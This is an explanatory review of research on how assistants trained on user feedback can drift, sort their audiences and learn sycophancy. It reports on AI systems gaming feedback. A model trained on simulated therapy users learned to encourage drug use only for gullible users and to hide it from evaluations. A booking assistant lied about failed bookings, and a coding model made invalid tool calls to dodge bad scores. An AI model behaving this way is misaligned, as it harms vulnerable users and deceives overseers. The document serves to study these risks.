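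The loop also occurs only if the groups want different things. Many questions have a clear, correct answer that would please careful and credulous users alike, and on those questions retraining on either group would push the assistant in the same direction. But a compromise acceptable to both groups isn't enough to prevent the loop. The classifier in the simulation had a setting that worked well for both groups, and retraining moved away from it because each group could do slightly better at the other's expense.

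Zhang and colleagues found that the mix of users holds steady if the developer equalises whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the developer needs to equalise error rates between the groups. Equalising something else can fail. In their simulations, three common fairness rules often left mostly one group in the audience, even when more people from the other group were joining. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is equally accurate for everyone could still lose careful users if flattery puts them off.

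### Will retraining settle down?

Theorists call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data that its next version learns from. The best-known result in this field, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) restate in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down:

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction of training, and γ is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Roughly, retraining settles if people react mildly to changes in the model and the loss rises sharply around the best setting. The result isn't guaranteed to be good, because the model settles where it best fits the audience it has produced, and that audience may be lopsided.

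*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains why this guarantee generally doesn't cover repeated rounds of RLHF. A small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the trained assistant, and so in the answers that people judge next. Without a limit on ε, the theorem doesn't apply, although retraining may still settle in practice. The theory is also incomplete for changing rater pools. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a mathematical study of preference learning, treats the people who judge a model as fixed, but acknowledges that in deployment both the users and the rater pool shift in response to the model. It calls this the most important applied problem it leaves open.

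Retraining can go wrong even if nobody leaves. Valdrighi and colleagues study lenders, who learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. Their proof uses an extreme case in which everyone would repay, but the model's rule accepts only one applicant in ten. A lender who retrains on the accepted applicants sees only repaid loans and moves the rule to one end of its range. With repayment data for everyone, the lender would have moved it to the opposite end. The population never changes in this case, so the missing data cause the whole error. Careful users who keep using an assistant but never rate it leave a similar gap in the data, except that the users, not the developer, decide whose opinions are missing.

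A developer can also misread the opinions it does receive. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained a small language model every night on the attempts from that day that a separate model judged successful, based on the user's reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite ways of giving up for approval, and three of the five shopping agents trained with it collapsed. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. A better judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The mix of users did not change, so these experiments are not evidence of sorting, but they do suggest what could happen to a small model once most of the people judging it accept its failures.

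### What if people can switch to another assistant?

So far, people who disliked the system could only leave. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users can choose between several systems. In their model, each group gradually moves towards the system that gives it the lowest loss, while each system adjusts to reduce the loss of its current users.

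They proved that the total loss across all groups and systems never rises. In almost every stable outcome, each group ends up entirely with one system. The exception is when a group splits among several systems that all serve it as well as possible, but a tiny change in tastes would upset that balance.

Sorting can make people better off. In the earlier example, both groups had a loss of 1 with a single assistant at the compromise. With two assistants, one can settle at −1 and the other at +1, and everyone's loss is 0. Careful users would have an assistant that suits them, but the other assistant would no longer get their feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates a similar split along political lines.

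However, the total loss may stop falling while it is still well above its minimum. Dean and colleagues construct a case with three groups and two systems. Suppose, for example, that 45% of people want the answer 0, 45% want 1 and 10% want 5. The average loss is lowest, at 0.23, when one system answers 0.5 for the two large groups and the other answers 5 for the small one. But if the first group has one system to itself and the other two groups share the second, the answers settle at 0 and about 1.7. Nobody wants to switch, but the average loss is 1.31, almost six times the minimum, and most of it falls on the smallest group.

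In this model, adding systems usually reduces total loss but can leave some groups worse off. Both happened in simulations with 50 groups. *Competing AI* (2020), an earlier study of competing predictors, found that on one dataset, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competitors. With too many competitors, each had too little data to learn from.

Dean and colleagues also account for people who opt out by adding an imaginary system that never changes. A careful user who goes back to search engines and textbooks would count as one of its users. A low total loss can therefore include people who have given up on AI assistants. The total can also fall while an assistant's answers get worse if loss measures dissatisfaction, because a credulous user who accepts wrong answers has a low loss.

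*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion because it considers how well each system would serve the whole population, including people who don't use it. In its model, people follow a fixed preference for one provider, such as brand loyalty, with probability τ, and otherwise choose the system with the lowest loss. If τ is at least one half, a system can fit its own users perfectly and be arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even when a model that serves everyone well exists. The system can't learn to serve the others because it never sees their data. In one test on census data, a system in this situation predicted people's employment status with about 60% accuracy, compared with nearly 80% for a model trained on everyone.

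The two results are compatible because people can be content with the systems they have chosen while each system becomes worse for people who don't use it. A developer that looks only at its own users' ratings would miss this decline.

It is less clear whether the market would provide an assistant for careful users. In the market modeled by *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), a small advantage with the most common type of user can let one AI model take over completely. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates real differences in taste from votes on Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models. It finds these differences large enough to change which model is best for a given person and prompt. If people chose a model for each prompt, or a service chose for them, models with less common strengths would still attract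 users. If people stay with one provider, the industry may settle on the model with the highest average appeal and serve less common tastes poorly.

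## Can a model learn to please credulous users and behave well with the rest?

Careful users leave an assistant, or complain about it, because of the answers it gives them. If the assistant can tell who is careful, it can give those people accurate answers and flatter the people who like flattery. Careful users then have no reason to leave, and the assistant earns more approval than it could by treating everyone the same way.

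In the example of the two styles, 60% of each group approve of style A, while 30% of careful users and 80% of credulous users approve of style B. The table shows overall approval when half the users are credulous and when only 2% are.

| Who gets which style | Approval if 50% are credulous | Approval if 2% are credulous |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone gets B | 55% | 31% |
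| Careful users get A, credulous users get B | 70% | 60.4% |

A model scores best with both groups by pleasing credulous users and behaving well with the rest. It doesn't have to plan this, because training rewards a reply in its context, which includes whatever the model knows about the user.

### An experiment with gullible patients

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model that learned to please credulous users and behave well with the rest. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by other language models, and a language model rated every conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth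 as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons. Then they repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

They tried four settings. In the first tests, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour:

- A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drinking, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.
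- A booking assistant, whose booking tool always failed, learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.
- An advice chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of things like gambling, which made users more likely to try them.
- A chatbot that answered political questions learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The model had behaved almost entirely well at the start, apart from some of its advice, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Such behaviour also increased in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The Gemma-2 comparison covers the four settings, but not the mixed-user test described next.

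Real therapy patients would not all reward a chatbot for encouraging their addictions, so the researchers split the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users are extremely credulous users whom a harmful reply can win over. Before each conversation, the chatbot read a profile that looked like its memory of earlier sessions, with the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the traits, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The two kinds of user also rated harmful replies differently.

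Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading as the gameable share shrank. In one example from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The chatbot tells him to take the dose when his profile describes him as treating its words as absolute truth, but encourages him to stay clean when the profile instead describes him as willing to examine what his addiction does to his family.

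### How clear does the cue have to be?

The researchers then changed the cue and used equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profiles described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious at first.

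Another version had no profile, and the opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell users apart when it could reply only once, but had no trouble over two turns. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to identify the gameable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with other users.

Mistakes like these matter more when gameable users are rare. If the same rates held with 20 gameable users in 1,000, the model would harm 15 of them and 196 of the others, and those 196 would mark it down. In the example of the two styles, switching from A to B raises the chance of approval by 20 points for a credulous user and lowers it by 30 for a careful one. Style B therefore raises expected approval only if the person is more than 60% likely to be credulous. In an evenly split audience, a cue that is 1.5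 times as common among credulous users as among careful ones is enough to reach that threshold. If only 2% of users are credulous, the cue has to be about 74 times as common among them. The written profiles supplied such a cue, but real conversations may rarely contain one.

### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If 2% of users receive harmful replies, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations will see one on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. Overall approval doesn't reveal the harm either, because it rises from 60% to 60.4% in the table, which a developer would read as a small improvement.

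Standard tests miss this behaviour because their prompts leave out the cue that triggers it. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, one where the user adds a guess to a quiz question and one where the user asks for feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution. They also measured how often the model completed sentences in a toxic way. None of these prompts describes a gullible patient, which is the cue the therapy model responds to. Even when training had used only gameable users, the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

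Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An attacker usually plants it, but here it came from ordinary feedback. Finding it requires test conversations that resemble the training data, and outsiders seldom have that data.

A developer who asks the model to reason in writing before it replies may still miss the problem. In the therapy setting, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice in these notes as good for the user, which would reassure anyone who took them at face value. In the restaurant owner's case, it also mentioned validating his beliefs to keep him coming back. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they are weak evidence of intent.

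### Why safety data and AI judges didn't fix it

The researchers first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while it continued to harm gameable users.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, yet the model still learned to produce more of them. A likely explanation is that users still preferred the slightly more encouraging conversations among those that passed the filter, and the model became more encouraging than any example it had seen.

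In the booking setting, the judge's instructions explained that users couldn't see the failed bookings and that hiding an error was deception. The model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Talking them out of it got better ratings than admitting the error, and the judge often missed it.

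### Do real users behave like the simulated ones?

One objection is that the researchers wrote the users' credulity into their profiles. The favourite-colour test partly answers this, since the model could target people without any description of their character. But in every version the researchers created two kinds of user and made their ratings differ. Real people may not divide so neatly. Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed how much flattery raised people's ratings of an assistant. If people's responses to flattery differ that little, a model has little to gain by telling them apart.

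Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority who reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way, but the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found make that evidence much weaker. Micah Carroll, who co-led the experiment with gullible patients, also co-wrote this critique. Chandna and colleagues stress that feedback from paid raters differs from feedback from users, and a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses.

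Companies have since trained larger models on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version with the strongest training received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

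The Love reactions that steered this part of the training appear on only about 0.1% of messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted Love reactions could read up to ten earlier turns of conversation, enough to pick up cues about the user. However, Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so their results don't show whether trusting users received different answers from sceptical ones.

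In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that learned to behave differently depending on the task, rather than the user. The software company Cursor trained the model on users' responses to the live product and released new versions as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

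### Do larger models adapt to who is asking?

In several newer experiments, researchers gave models information about a user, without training them on that user's feedback, and tested whether their behaviour changed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either the conversations or a short profile based on them. With the profile, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

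*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with invented users and measured how often the models agreed with claims they should have challenged. Giving a model a profile of the user raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

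Another result from the same experiment comes closer to targeting. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% from users who seemed open to it. In the human preference data the researchers examined, people also favoured agreeable answers more strongly in conversations with closed-minded users. Training on such data could teach a model to correct people who welcome it and give in to those who don't. But the researchers didn't train a model on the human data to test this, and the overall preference for agreement was weak.

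Most of the agreement that user profiles produce may not be targeted at particular users. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases involved a question that triggered sycophancy with a quarter or fewer of the invented users. Most of the other cases occurred with nearly any profile. A model that becomes more agreeable whenever it has a profile would flatter careful users too, and might drive them away.

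*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitation more directly. The researchers gave 15 models, acting as customer-service assistants, a hidden instruction to promote an option the model would not normally recommend. They compared replies to customers who mentioned a weakness with replies to customers who said the opposite. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money problems to push the option. The nine open models did this 10 percentage points more often when a customer was short of money than when money was no issue.

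But the models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than customers who said they did, and not understanding a subject is closer to credulity than being poor is. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting of any weakness. The instruction also came from the company deploying the assistant, so the experiment shows that current models can exploit a personal detail, but it doesn't show that users' approval teaches them to do so.

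Jiang and colleagues report that Sabour and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This supports the least certain assumption in the experiment with gullible patients, that real people can reward advice that harms them.

The follow-ups confirm parts of the original finding in larger models and with real people. None of them trains a model on real users' approval and then checks whether credulous users get worse answers, so the evidence for the full result still comes only from simulated users.

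### What changes if nobody leaves?

Unlike audience sorting, targeting can leave the mix of users unchanged. Careful users keep rating, but they rate only the answers written for them. The approval of a few credulous users decides what those few are shown, so careful users' complaints can't protect them from bad answers that nobody else sees.

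## Do models drift apart when each learns from the users it attracts?

An assistant that adapts its answers to each user can keep both careful and credulous people, but one that answers everyone the same way will lose some of them to other assistants, which then learn from those users' ratings. In Dean and colleagues' theory, each group of users usually ends up with one system that specialises in pleasing it.

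The closest test of this loop on language models is *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, which Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues published in September 2026. They sorted users by political party, not by how carefully they judge answers. An experiment with people tested which model users choose, training runs tested how a model changes when it learns from users of one party, and a simulation combined the two.

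### Do people choose a model by its politics?

The evidence on choice comes from a companion experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues with 1,884 participants in the United States. They judged answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels.

Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and by 19.9 points in the one that paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Paying for accuracy didn't stop people from choosing along party lines. The payment may not have caused the larger gap, since participants had seen answers from each system by then.

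Overall, 71% of people also returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among four at random. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 65% without brand names and 77% with them, so brand loyalty explains only part of the tendency to return.

Even the larger gap leaves a lot of overlap. If two assistants competed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 19.9 points would give each an audience split roughly 60 to 40.

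People choose more along political lines when a system's politics are obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two fact-checking bots on the same model, GPT 5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and views. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both bots changed people's trust in headlines even when the bots were wrong, so people who chose a bot that shared their politics could not be relied on to catch its mistakes.

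### What happens when each copy learns from one party?

Törnberg and colleagues tested how an audience changes a model by training pairs of identical copies on feedback from simulated users. In each pair, one copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other copy's users were the reverse. The questions were multiple-choice and came from Pew Research Center surveys, for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions. Fifty simulated users then each picked a best and a worst answer, and training moved the copy towards the answers they preferred.

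The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. Averaged over five training runs, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.) In every run, the answers from the copy trained mostly on Democrats were more popular with Democrats, on average, than the other copy's answers.

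The design made it easy for the copies to diverge, partly because an audience split 90 to 10 is far more lopsided than one split 60 to 40. Simulated Democrats also always preferred the available answer with the most support among real Democrats. If real Democrats had split 55 to 45, all the simulated ones would have chosen the majority's answer.

The copies diverged much less when the training was weaker. With one pass through the data instead of two, and steps a third of the size, they differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Some of the divergence in the main experiment may be noise, because it included no pair of copies trained on the same audience to show how much copies differ by chance. But noise would not have moved the answers in the expected political direction every time.

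The researchers also checked whether the copies had learned something broader than a list of opinions. They removed one area of politics at a time, such as economic policy, from the training questions and tested the copies on that area alone. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8% of these questions, or 33.7% when the instructions were worded differently. Mistral's copies split reliably along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's differences followed party lines less consistently. The foreign-policy test contained only eight questions, so its results are especially uncertain.

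If carelessness spreads from one subject to another, as party preferences did in Qwen, an assistant that lost its careful users because of its medical answers could also get worse at legal questions, even though no users left because of its legal answers.

### Does pooling feedback keep models together?

Pooling means training each model on feedback from all the models' users instead of only its own. The researchers tested it on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by gradually replacing each copy's one-sided feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population.

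| Share of feedback that was pooled | Questions on which the copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably noise.

Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once, on this one model. In a separate test with the same settings as the top row but a different random seed, the copies differed on 26.9% of questions rather than 31.9%. The overall drop from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger than that five-point difference, but the exact size of each step is uncertain.

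Pooling ratings can restore careful users' opinions only if those users still rate answers somewhere. Suppose one assistant has 200 careful users and 800 credulous ones, and a rival has 800 careful and 200 credulous. In the example of the two styles, the first assistant's users would give the smoother, less accurate style B 70% approval and style A 60%. If the two companies pooled their ratings, A would win by 60% to 55%. But if the 800 careful users had gone back to search engines instead of joining the rival, the pool would contain too few careful users to change the result.

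Rival companies also have good reasons not to share their data. Narang and colleagues propose that a developer instead send questions to competitors' models and train its own model on the answers. They prove that this limits the model's average loss across the whole population if the competitors are good enough, for example if one is a known market leader that serves everyone well. An assistant that had lost its careful users could learn this way from one that had kept them, but if most of its competitors flattered their users, it would learn to do the same.

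### The loop in simulation

For the full loop, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user has a fixed political position *x* between −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and most users are near −0.4 or 0.4. The models start close to the centre, with small random differences. In every round, each user chooses a model with a probability proportional to e^*U*, where the appeal of model *m* is

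*U* = −α|*x* − *zₘ*| + ρ · (1 if the user chose *m* last time, otherwise 0).

Here *zₘ* is the model's political position, α is how much users care about political fit and ρ is the strength of habit. The model then learns from the people who chose it:

*zₘ*(*t* + 1) = *zₘ*(*t*) + η[*fₘ* − *zₘ*(*t*)] − λ*zₘ*(*t*).

The average feedback from the model's users is *fₘ*. In the main version, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so in each round the model moves 5% of the way towards its users' average and 1% of the way back to the centre. Users care strongly about fit (α = 4) and have no habits (ρ = 0).

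In this version, small differences between the models grew into large ones. The correlation between the models' starting and final positions was 0.974, so a model's slight initial lean largely determined where it finished.

As a control, the researchers let users choose as usual but shuffled their feedback before passing it to the models. Each model then learned from a random sample of everyone's opinions, and the differences between models largely disappeared. So for models to drift apart in the simulation, users had to sort themselves and each model had to learn from its own users.

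The loop can also fade. A model slightly to the right of the others attracts an audience whose average position is about 0.41α times the model's lead, where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. Putting this into the update rule shows that small differences grow if

0.41 · α · η > η + λ.

With the settings above, α has to be greater than about 2.9. If λ is 0.05, the threshold rises to 4.9, and an α of 4 is no longer enough. Weaker training also raises the threshold. The researchers estimate η at about 0.017 for their weaker training, which puts the threshold at 3.9. Habit lowers it. If ρ matches the 71% of people who returned to the same system, the threshold falls from 2.9 to about 1.8, because habit keeps people longest with the models that suit them.

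The researchers calculated α for two assumed values of *d*, each competing model's distance from the midpoint between the two. They had to assume *d* because the same gap between the parties in the choice experiment could mean that people care a lot about small political differences or a little about large ones. The last two columns use the thresholds of 2.9 and 1.8.

| Gap in choices | Assumed *d* | Implied α | Differences grow without habit? | Differences grow with habit? |
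|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | No | No |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | No | Yes |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | No | Yes |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | Yes | Yes |

The main simulation used an α near the top of this range. The column with habit is probably too pessimistic, because some people returned to a system for its politics, and α already accounts for that. Whether real assistants would drift apart therefore depends on how different they seem to their users, which the researchers had to assume.

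### What carries over to careful and credulous users?

The training result should carry over best. Copies of a model diverged because two groups preferred different answers, and the method doesn't require those groups to be political parties. If careful and credulous users consistently prefer different answers, training on one group should move a model away from a copy trained on the other. But the researchers chose questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. Careful and credulous users should disagree mainly where an answer contains a flaw that only careful users notice.

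The evidence on choice is harder to apply to less critical users. Törnberg and colleagues never let people choose between the trained copies, so they did not show that users sort themselves in response to the differences that training produced. Participants in the companion experiment chose among well-known commercial systems, and a Republican can pick Grok on reputation alone. By contrast, no company advertises an assistant for people who don't check its answers. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers didn't learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, so a less accurate copy might lose few users.

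Everyone in the simulation also chooses a model and gives feedback in every round, so it leaves out the possibility that careful users can stop using AI or keep using it without giving feedback. If they did either, shuffling or pooling the remaining feedback would not recover their opinions.

Drifting towards Democrats' opinions doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, but drifting towards the preferences of credulous users probably does, and those users are the least likely to notice the errors.

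A company could also avoid the split by having one model adapt to each user, as ChatGPT already does slightly on political questions. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory on and off, and turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

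### What does a model learn from an audience that can't check?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn when they compete for the approval of people who can't detect a false claim. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personal histories, who each chose one. Training reinforced the version most of them chose. In the method shown in the table, the model also learned to predict what these people thought of the two versions.

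The simulated people saw only the messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them. If a pitch for a watch case said the case was silicone, they couldn't know that the model had made this up. The design therefore made everyone in the audience credulous about invented facts.

El and Zou tested the trained models against the originals on about 1,000 new items per task. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. They also used GPT-4o to check the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation.

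| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Each row compares gains and harms from the same training run, whereas the paper's abstract combines figures from different runs.

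Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, but the size of the change varied widely. In sales, it was only three or four extra messages per thousand, and Qwen's messages barely became more popular. Qwen's social media posts won more contests than anything else in the table, and the share containing disinformation almost tripled. One post raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, yet fewer of them contained disinformation. Competing for an audience that can't check facts therefore often, but not always, made the models less truthful.

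In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people also preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they were judging which description made them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show whether the misleading claims helped.

The audience also affected what the models learned. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by details such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation in sales again increased, by 18% on average. Election disinformation had increased by about 25% with the original audience, but on average it did not change with this one.

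The audience stayed the same in both versions, so a model couldn't lose users by misleading them. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to what a model might learn after such users have left than to whether they would leave.

### How could someone test this for carefulness?

An experiment on carefulness could borrow most of this method. Researchers would give people a set of answers in one field, some with planted errors, invented sources or undeserved praise, and classify those who caught most of the flaws as careful and the rest as credulous. Both groups would then judge the same new pairs of answers. The researchers would train one copy of a model on feedback that was 90% from careful users, another on feedback that was 90% from credulous users, and two more on an even mixture, to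 measure how much copies differ by chance. They would then recruit new participants, test their carefulness in the same way and give them the two contrasting copies under neutral labels. These people would use the copies for their own work for several months and could switch between them, ignore the rating buttons or stop using both, with no bonus for staying. If 60% of credulous users and 50% of careful ones chose the copy trained mainly on credulous users, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finally, the researchers would retrain each copy on its own users' ratings, and retrain duplicates on the same ratings shuffled between the two audiences. If careful users then left the copy that had learned from its own audience faster than they left its shuffled duplicate, the experiment would have shown the whole feedback loop.

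## What do ratings and usage data from deployed assistants show?

Companies that run AI assistants know which users came back and which gave a thumbs up or down, but they rarely know which were careful, so their published records don't establish whether careful users leave. The records do show how user approval misled one developer, and how hard it is to explain a year of rising approval at another. They also suggest that unhappy users give feedback more often than happy ones, which lowers measured approval, but come back less often, which raises it.

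### A flattering update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent Monday restoring the previous version.

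The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the thumbs signal contributed.

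Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing a small number of people using the new version with people using the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, although none of the checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The New York Times later investigated these events. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says that the new version won the A/B test because its users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning and says the testers worried mainly about tone and style.

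If the decision did depend on return rates, the average could have hidden a loss of careful users. Suppose 60% of both careful and credulous users return to the old version, while 50% of careful users and 75% of credulous users return to the new one. If the two groups are the same size, the average rises from 60% to 62.5%. Neither account breaks down the actual return rates by these groups.

The episode shows that user approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show that careful users had left or stopped giving feedback. The test users may simply have enjoyed the flattery, as most participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Critics were evidently still using ChatGPT when the update reached everyone, because their backlash helped get it withdrawn within days.

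A sudden change makes complaints like these more likely. If an assistant becomes more flattering gradually, critics may never all notice at the same time. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received a stream of emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

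OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers' judgement. Both changes would help against audience sorting, because those testers don't stop testing when they dislike a model. Two other promises offer less protection. OpenAI planned an optional early testing phase, but people who volunteer for one may differ from those who don't. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A developer can measure long-term satisfaction only among people who still use the model, so in the example of the two styles, waiting six months would only have made the developer more confident in style B.

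### Rising approval of Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort what a user believes, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them, declare a partner toxic or write intimate messages that the user sends unchanged. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

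In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential of any kind became more common between October 2024 and October 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 76% to 84% over the same period.

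Audience sorting would produce both trends, but so would several other things. The researchers considered four explanations for the increase in risky conversations:

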